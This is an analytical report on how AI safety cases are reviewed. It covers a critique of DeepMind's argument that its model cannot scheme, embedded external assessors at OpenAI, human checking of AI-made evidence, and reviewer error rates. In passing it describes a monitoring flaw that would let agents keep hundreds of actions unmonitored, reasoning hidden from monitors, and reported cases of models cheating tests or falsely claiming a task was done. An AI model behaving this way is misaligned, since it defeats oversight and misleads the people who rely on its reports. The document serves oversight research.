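The conclusion follows because a model cannot cause harm that requires both abilities if it lacks either one. DeepMind supported line 1 with published research and its own threat analysis, and line 2 with tests of the model. Both lines are critical items. If line 1 is false, even flawless test results do not show that the model is safe.

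Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first studied how safety cases work. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and noted concerns before the group began any structured analysis, which was sensible because one person's first impression can easily steer a team. They checked the scope of the case and built their own model of the system it described. They also brainstormed ways an AI model working inside the company might cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail. Two reviewers went through every element of the argument, taking a branch each and then criticising each other's work, and recorded the defeaters they found. The team also searched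 the literature for counterexamples and drew up three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for other conclusions.

Two members of the team tried to assess formally how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend the technique only if time permits.

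The reviewers' most serious concern was with line 1. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported this with only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy, and gave no worked examples or formal analysis. They also offered two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million.

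These examples are weaker than they appear. Both were accidents, so nobody had anything to hide, whereas a saboteur would have to conceal at least that the change was harmful. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, both show that ordinary controls can let through a single disastrous change, which is close to the opposite of what DeepMind had assumed.

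The research that DeepMind cited on situational awareness had a similar problem. The reviewers thought it supported the idea that such awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not that a model needs at least a "basic" level to cause severe harm. They also pointed out that developers want more of some of these abilities because they make a model more useful. DeepMind would therefore be working to create conditions that would invalidate its safety case, and the reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

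Much of the rest of the review concerned material that the team did not have:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, or had written it only as research;
- what counted as "severe harm", and whether the case covered a model's mistakes or people's misuse of it;
- whether the "model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and filters;
- which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it, for what, and under what oversight;
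- the analyses of hazards and risks that engineers in older industries would prepare before writing a safety case.

Some of this may exist inside DeepMind, but the reviewers didn't have it, so they had to define severe harm themselves and estimate how rigorous the case needed to be. DeepMind could fairly object that they reviewed a slightly different case from the one it wrote.

This safety case was also relatively easy to review. Barrett and colleagues praise its clear structure and say it is unusually open about its own possible defeaters. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped devise Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so their good opinion of it deserves some caution. But their objections to line 1 don't depend on the method, and anyone can check them against DeepMind's text.

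The team found the main weakness in a premise that DeepMind had supported with a paragraph of reasoning and no data. A rule requiring people to recheck 10% of the test results, or even all of them, would have sent reviewers to line 2 instead.

### METR's work with Anthropic

Barrett and colleagues regard METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the closest work to their own, but say one difference is that they had limited contact with the developer. Close contact helped METR form its own view of Anthropic's models, but its later study of the company's research contains redactions, so readers have to take much of that view on trust.

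In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. Employees should share information with them except in categories that the company thinks carry a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

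A model's architecture can matter a great deal to its safety case, though leaks are a reasonable worry. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI has since dismissed had raised concerns inside the company about possible new designs that would make models harder to understand or control. Many monitoring systems read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. If M's developer relied on such a monitor, a reviewer would want to know whether the next version of M did more of its reasoning where the monitor couldn't read it. A reviewer without access to the design might have to take the developer's word.

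### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI tried out this kind of access from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

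OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a later safety case cited this review as evidence, someone would need to test the patches.

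On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and promised "deep access" to resources such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of models.

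Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people working for four months. It will examine whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. The team will assess four claims, quoted by thezvi: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could be part of a safety case, so Apollo's work should be closer to reviewing an argument than ordinary model testing is.

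Of the other three, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety-case documentation, and both organisations intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. For the purposes of a review standard he is probably right, because the work helps the author of a safety case more than it checks the case.

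Apollo's terms are the most informative about what an embedded reviewer can tell the public. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

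The rules are tighter for conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish anything based on what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose M's developer had the same agreement, and an engineer told an assessor that the AI grader had been marking usable answers as harmless. If the answers were within the agreed scope, the assessor could regrade them and publish the result. Otherwise, readers might learn only that the developer had declined to confirm something.

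OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not chosen.

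The three dismissed researchers consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge and say it makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They are not neutral, since OpenAI fired them in early October. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company cited what it called clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. But one of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him the breach of trust was contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who wants to tell Apollo something awkward now has to do it with OpenAI's knowledge, a few weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs.

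The critics are right that the published terms do not give the assessors employee-level access. The narrow scopes are easier to defend, since a reviewer who has to settle four stated claims may do better work than one invited to look around. The larger gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. No outsider is therefore responsible for finding out whether the three approvers read the safety case before letting a training run go ahead.

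### How much time and access a review takes

The DeepMind review took roughly 600 hours, with six people each working one day a week for thirteen weeks. The team examined one published safety case about one kind of risk and spent part of the time learning the method. The summer pilot at OpenAI lasted 16 working days, so its two researchers spent about 250 hours on site if they worked full time. Apollo's assessment of four claims about subversion could take 24 person-months, six times the effort of the DeepMind review.

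The reviewers worked with the people and time they had, and nobody has repeated a review with half the hours to see what it would miss, so these figures don't establish a minimum. But they do make it hard to believe that one person could properly review a complete frontier safety case in an afternoon, particularly if it covered biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as scheming.

More time would not have made up for missing access. Barrett and colleagues could have spent another year on DeepMind's paper without learning who at Google was using the model. METR and Redwood found flaws in a working system in less than half the time because they could read its code. But reading code would not have told anyone whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. To check the evidence, a reviewer of M would need the 4,000 answers and the grader's instructions. The reviewer would also need enough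 time away from that material to consider whether line 2 addresses the right danger.

A standard that sets a minimum number of review hours should also require reviewers to record what they asked to see, whom they asked to interview and which requests the developer refused. Otherwise, a developer could meet the minimum by giving six capable reviewers three months but only a summary to read.

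## Deciding what a person must check when AI did part of the work

A reviewer with full access and three months still has to decide what to read. A cautious rule of checking everything AI touched would exclude almost nothing, because AI now touches almost everything at a frontier developer. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) also objects that uniform review doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification. Tan, of Queen's University Belfast, proposes dividing an engineering project into small units of work. For each unit, the engineers would decide how AI takes part, what evidence would justify accepting the result, and what to do if the evidence falls short.

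### An inventory of the case

A safety case already comes in small units, its items. Adapting Tan's method to them might give a procedure like this:

1. List every item and note what would make it false.
2. Record who or what produced each item and who or what checked it, down to the version of any AI model.
3. Mark the critical items by supposing each one false and asking whether the main claim would still stand.
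4. Trace each critical item back through its data, code and instructions until you reach raw records or work that a person has checked.
5. Have someone other than the author check every critical item, unless the record shows that a person has already done so and looked at the inputs too.

The following example is invented. Suppose the full safety case for M has 40 items, of which 12 are critical, and the first three steps give this result:

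| History of the item | All items | Critical items |
|---|---|---|
| A person produced it and another person checked it | 10 | 4 |
| A person produced it and nobody else checked it | 7 | 3 |
| AI produced it and a person checked it | 8 | 2 |
| AI produced it and only AI, or nobody, checked it | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 12 |

Six critical items need a new check. AI produced the three in the fourth row, and people wrote the other three, which have had no second reader. A rule that people must check only the critical items AI produced would miss the three that people wrote, even though people make mistakes too.

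Step 4 raises the number again, to eight. One of the four critical items in the first row is the table reporting two usable answers in 4,000. An engineer compiled it, and a colleague confirmed that the rows add up. However, a language model wrote the grading script, which counts any answer over a certain length as a refusal. Long, detailed answers are the most likely to help someone build a weapon, so the count of usable answers excludes the worst ones. Nobody could discover this by rereading the table. Another item in the same row is a statistician's estimate of how often M's filters fail, calculated from logs that an AI model had labelled. Both items looked human-made and human-checked, but each needs a new check because it depends on an AI model's work.

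AI work of this sort is easy to overlook because it seems mechanical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) points out that when an AI agent tests a model for bad behaviour, it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. The paper gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer looking for bugs in the code could easily overlook the filename.

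Someone other than the author should also check the labels from step 3, because a developer can shrink the review by calling an item non-critical. The 28 non-critical items include 12 that AI produced and no person has checked. Automated review and a few human spot checks should be enough for those 12, provided the case would still hold if any of them were removed.

### What kind of check each item needs

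The eight items don't all need the same kind of review. Suppose two of them are facts that a program can check, such as whether the testers attacked the same version of M that the developer will release. For those two, a person only needs to make sure that the program compares the right things.

Tan tried this approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, a workflow with 17 units. An AI system wrote a program to generate the part's geometry, and Tan's procedure accepted the program only after it had passed 23 fixed checks. Nobody had to trust the AI system, because the results of the checks did not depend on where the program came from. Later in the analysis, some of the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate, so the procedure referred those results to an engineer instead of passing them. Tan, who devised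 the method, led this single study and does not claim that it shows the structure to be safe.

Tan stresses that fixed checks show only that the work meets the written specification, which may leave out part of what the engineers need. A person has to compare the specification with the original requirement.

Two more of the eight items depend on thousands of similar judgments, such as the grades on M's answers. A person can recheck a random sample of these. If about ln(1/δ)/α rechecks find no errors, they show with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is below α. Tan calculates that 95% confidence requires 299 rechecks for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

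The grader marked 3,998 of M's answers as harmless. If a reviewer rechecked 299 of them and found no errors, the grader's error rate could still be almost 1%. That would mean nearly 40 usable answers, about twenty times as many as the developer reported. To lower that limit to four, the reviewer would need to recheck 2,995 answers by Tan's formula, or around 2,100 if the question concerns only these answers and not the grader's reliability in general. Both figures assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

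The remaining four items call for judgment. One is line 2, the argument that M is safe enough if it almost never helps anyone make a biological weapon. Sampling doesn't help because the developer makes this argument once, and Tan will not assign an error rate to a one-off decision. For such units, Tan requires a named and authorised person to accept the work and record their reasons and the evidence they consulted. Tan says this guarantees that someone with authority made the decision, but not that they were right.

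### Why errors in AI-made research may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to catch AI's mistakes less often than they catch people's, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

One concern is a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of models is safe. Some of that research has clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem. The problem is tasks that have no clear standard and that people misjudge in systematic ways. For example, researchers can't safely deploy a very capable model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they test weaker models or use artificial situations. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the very capable model in real use.

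Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why AI's errors on such tasks might escape review. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain after training tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would not, and they produce work faster than anyone can read it carefully. Eventually, some of their arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

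In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before that happens.

The evidence for all this is weaker than the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But those figures don't measure how often reviewers miss this behavior, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present. They do not report an experiment comparing how well reviewers find errors in AI-made and human-made research. Their claim is a prediction, though the point about training on approval is hard to dismiss.

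Their second worry is that studies can all be wrong for the same reason, even when each is sound as far as it goes. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI agents may also share weights, training data and quirks from their training.

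The blog post *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic. It proposes that models could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would help with errors that vary from run to run, but much less with errors that every run repeats. Using a different company's model would only partly solve this, because in a study of more than 350 language models cited by Tan, the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

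This exposes a gap in step 3 of the procedure, where the reviewer supposes that items are false one at a time. In the invented safety case for M, three of the non-critical items are separate tests of M's filters, all scored by the same AI-written script. The main claim would still hold if only one of these items were false, but not if all three were. The reviewer should therefore suppose them false together, and the shared script becomes the ninth thing a person has to check.

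Anthropic has responded to Bowkis and colleagues by distinguishing between kinds of research. It built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, each working on one known way that models depart from their developers' intentions. Each automated researcher proposes a fix, trains a model with it for about 30 minutes and tries to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks over many rounds. Anthropic calls this work "comparatively safe to automate" because the test of a fix is a benchmark score rather than a fallible person's judgment.

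There is good reason to automate the search for fixes, but someone still has to decide whether a better score means a safer model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its benchmarks are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. Its experiments covered ten failures, and the findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. If a developer cited these findings in a safety case, a person could leave the scores to a program but would need to check whether they support the developer's claim.

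### Whether people must understand why the scheme works

This point also applies to automated safety research as a whole, in an argument known as "automation collapse." Suppose an AI system invents a new way of making models safe, and people accept it because it passes experiments they designed. Even if they don't have to understand the method, they still need a reason to think that passing those experiments shows it is safe. For instance, they might have to explain why an AI system trying hard to do well on the experiments had not just learned to exploit their weaknesses. A convincing explanation would need as much human scrutiny as a safety method designed by people, so the automated scheme "collapses" into a human one.

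Collapse in this sense isn't necessarily bad, because the scheme may still be much faster than working by hand. The alternative is to let AI systems supply the explanation too and have people check the systems' reasoning, which raises the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

The argument allows people to rely on things they don't understand, as long as they understand why the tests of those things are good evidence. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, but they do know why a randomised trial is good evidence that a drug works. For M's reviewers, the argument implies that a person must always check the items explaining why a test result is good enough, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

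Some researchers think a carefully vetted AI adviser could come to assess safety better than the staff it replaced, in which case insisting on human judgment would make the decision worse. Developers could vet the adviser by removing recent safety research from its training data and checking whether it reached the same results. They could also compare its judgment with their own over several months.

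AI companies have in effect admitted that they will hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is the most developed account of how to do this, and mainly considers a developer with very little time. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job needs, and probably no more capable than the best human experts, because more capable systems are harder to oversee. If these systems were trustworthy enough to begin with, they could improve their own judgment and that of their successors. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers.

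That estimate assumes the hardest part has gone well, because Redwood Research mostly sets aside the possibility that the systems are scheming. It also says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better. It describes a partial version, where developers defer to AI on some tasks and keep people on others, that is closer to what a review standard could use.

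The comparison with people is fair. Nobody has shown that human experts are good at judging the safety of very capable models, and the experts who reviewed DeepMind's scheming case disputed one of its central premises. But developers can vet an adviser only on questions whose answers they know or can find out, and they would want its advice on the others. Someone has to explain why success on the questions developers can check should carry over to those they can't. If people can explain this convincingly, they have supplied the understanding that the collapse argument requires. Otherwise, they don't know whether the adviser is better than they are.

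If a rule-maker accepted an AI adviser's verdict in place of a person's, the model might still end up safer, but calling the safety case human-verified would be misleading. It would be better to include the verdict in the case as one more piece of evidence, along with the adviser's version and test record, and to have a person check the argument for relying on it.

### When a tool's output may go unchecked

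Aviation and car engineers have long had to decide when they can rely on software without checking its output. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, distinguishes tools that could introduce an error, such as compilers, from tools that could fail to detect one. Engineers can use a tool without qualifying it if people fully verify its output by hand. To skip that verification, they must first qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. Qualification is more demanding when the tool could do more damage or the software is more critical, so a compiler for flight controls needs stricter qualification than one for cabin lighting.

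*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches software for errors, lists what qualifying the tool would involve. The applicant has to document what the tool should do and what it does not cover, plan how to verify it, set up a process for reporting and resolving faults, and control versions so that engineers use only the qualified one.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers assess for each use of a tool whether a malfunction could introduce an error into something that affects safety, or fail to detect one. If it could, they assess how confident they are that some other step would prevent or catch the error. The tool needs no qualification if a malfunction could do neither, or if the engineers are highly confident that the error would be prevented or caught. Otherwise they must qualify the tool, by methods that depend on how likely they are to catch its errors and how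 serious the hazard is.

A general-purpose language model would be hard to qualify under either standard, because the limits of what it covers are hard to specify and the same prompt can produce different answers. Frequent new versions are an even more practical obstacle. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, while language models change quickly. It proposes adapting the standards, for example by requiring engineers to monitor a model's uncertainty as it writes code. That would help only if the model tended to be uncertain when it was wrong.

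A narrower use has better prospects. M's developer could keep to one version of the grader and one set of instructions, use it only on answers to questions about biological weapons, and measure its errors against biologists' grades. This would not qualify the grader under DO-330, but it would meet several of the same requirements. The result would hold only for that version and that kind of answer, a limit Tan says applies to any statistical guarantee. If the developer upgraded the grader halfway through the 4,000 answers, it would have to start measuring again.

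The second question in ISO 26262 concerns the steps that come after the tool. Engineers can use an unpredictable tool without qualifying it if a later step would reliably catch its mistakes. Tan's wing analysis took this approach, following an untrusted AI system with 23 checks. The same approach would suit the parts of M's safety case that a program can check, but it would help little with line 2, where the only later step is a person reading the argument.

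### Language models as authors and reviewers

Researchers have also begun to test language models directly on assurance cases, a broader category that covers security and reliability as well as safety. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Odu and colleagues, which found that the cases models wrote were "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify a critical system without human intervention.

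*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested models as reviewers of assurance cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four cases against each of four criteria separately. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this made 960 reviews. The cases were small, with 24 to 76 elements each, so M's invented case would be of typical size.

The models' reviews did identify real gaps. In a case for a pump that gives patients painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no supporting evidence. Prompts with step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative, but all four models' reviews sometimes included made-up details, such as references to elements that weren't in the case. The models' quality scores also differed. Yu and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement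 and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got values from −0.16 to 0.15.

These results are limited evidence about missed errors because Yu and colleagues had no answer key listing the flaws in each case. Instead, one of them rated all 960 reviews for qualities such as usefulness, so a review could score well and still overlook the worst flaw. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones would probably write better reviews, but measuring how much they miss would still require an answer key. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not yet replace them.

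Human judgments of AI-written criticism can be inconsistent too. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed 171 defeaters that AI had generated for two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the machinery that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as expected by chance. That comparison exaggerates their disagreement, because both experts gave most of the reasons top marks, which leaves little room to agree more often than chance. Still, if a developer had asked only one of them which defeaters to take seriously, the answer would have depended a good deal on which expert it was.

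Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score the defeaters automatically. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, which reflects both how many of the right cases the software finds and how few wrong ones it includes. The software learned from defeaters on which the two experts had agreed, so the score measures how well it reproduces their opinion, not whether they were right about the cruise control.

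For now, language models look more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. A mistaken defeater wastes some of a reviewer's time, but wrongly dismissing a doubt can leave a serious error in the case. M's developer could therefore let an AI reviewer add to the nine things that people must check, but not remove any. If the AI raised a plausible doubt about one of the four critical items that people had already checked, that item would go back on the list. The human reviewers should write down their own doubts before they see the AI's, so that the AI's doubts don't determine where they look.

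## How many errors human reviewers catch

The inventory of M's safety case left nine things for people to check. Those checks will help only if reviewers notice errors, and experiments suggest that expert reviewers miss most errors when they read quickly.

### Planted errors in medical papers

The clearest evidence comes from medical journals, which have tested their reviewers with papers containing deliberate mistakes. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports identified an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), who edited the journal at the time, reports in *Peer review* that no reviewer spotted more than five and 16% spotted none.

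In a larger trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, which suggests that the low counts were not due to reviewers stopping once they had found an error bad enough to reject the paper.

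The reviewers in this trial spent just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review. Training helped them a little, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Godlee's team asked some reviewers to sign their reports, and those reviewers found no more errors than the others. A journal reviewer who signs risks little more than embarrassment, so a signature that carried legal liability might help more, but this trial gives no reason to count on it.

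A safety case differs from a medical paper in ways that could push the 30% up or down. Its reviewers may have weeks to work and access to the raw data. But a full case is longer and covers several specialisms, and unlike reviewers of clinical trials, its reviewers have no settled list of common faults to look for. The figure is a reasonable guess for an expert's quick reading, but it shouldn't be treated as fixed for all human review.

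### Flaws in what is missing

Detection rates also vary widely around the 30% average, depending on the error. Over 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its authors had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. Reviewers did worse on errors about the study's context. They also struggle to notice what authors leave out. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

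Suppose M's safety case never considers what happens when a user connects M to software that orders laboratory supplies. A reviewer could correctly confirm that every item in the case is true and still not notice the omission.

AI tools may not catch all the errors that human reviewers miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so a person using these tools might also have to read many mistaken objections.

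Omissions are easier to find when a claim is exact. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The team reviewed every translation in depth and then had AI models audit it three times. The audits found mistakes that the human review had missed in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

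The audit prompt included suggestions to test special cases and try to disprove the statements. This works in mathematics because a single counterexample disproves a statement. A claim such as "M is safe enough to offer to the public" is too vague to disprove that way, so a reviewer has to think of the missing danger with little help from the text. Browning and colleagues don't say how many errors their own review had already caught, so their result doesn't give a detection rate for human reviewers. But it does show that careful specialists left errors in more than a fifth of the short, human-written statements they reviewed.

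### Accepting the machine's answer

Reviewers of AI-made work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors, following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine did not flag. M's reviewers could make both if they read the AI grader's verdicts before the answers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they thought well of AI. A review form that requires one click to agree but a written explanation to disagree would therefore tend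 to produce agreement.

Warnings do not reliably stop people from over-relying on AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment with 76 participants whose version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an outdated and insecure method of protecting data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame their reliance on this advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. M's biologists should therefore grade each answer without knowing how the AI graded it.

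In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are pessimistic about human review for a related reason. They argue that people typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. They add that people may be poor judges of what an AI system is doing because people and AI systems form different pictures of the world. Both are experienced safety engineers, but they are making an argument rather than reporting a measurement, and the experiments above suggest that the design of the task matters.

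### When AI writes more than people can review

The best evidence on how review changes as AI output grows comes from ordinary software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that each engineer should merge twice as many pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

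| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that received an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the other pull requests without it. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, but the company's records would look the same if they had barely read it.

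Reviewers had difficulty with the total volume of code, but they were about as careful with AI-written code as with other code. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise under the thinner review. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that the measure misses defects nobody has found. The measure would be even less reassuring for a safety case, because users of ordinary software find many of its bugs, whereas people might discover an error in M's case only after someone had used M to make a weapon.

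A developer could try to direct reviewers' limited attention by labelling AI output. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners, who each reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of similar length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. The files contained faults, but the researchers deliberately did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

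### People checking AI-written proofs and published papers

Mathematical proofs resemble safety cases more than code does, because a reader has to judge whether each step supports the conclusion. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had 30 mathematicians referee 39 AI-written proofs of research-level results, with two or three experts on each. The referees repeatedly complained that the proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult ones. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them.

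An AI-drafted case for M could have the same fault, with thirty pages on how the tests ran and one confident sentence on why the rate of dangerous answers is low enough. A reviewer who divided their time in proportion to page count would hardly look at that sentence. But the project doesn't show how good the referees were, because nobody had a complete list of the errors in the proofs.

Experts can also disagree about the same work. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several people grade AI proofs on a scale from 0 to 3. Of 144 pairs of grades, 56% matched exactly and 90% were within one point. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a cited result was real and so marked the proof wrong. Adding a less specialised reviewer can therefore introduce mistakes as well as catch them.

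AI can help people find errors. The graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) said they felt noticeably faster and more accurate with AI-written summaries. *To Err Is Human* (2025) offers firmer evidence on published AI research. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers who examined each one confirmed 263, of which they considered 86 substantive. The checker found only 60% of the errors planted in a separate test, so the papers probably contained other mistakes that it missed.

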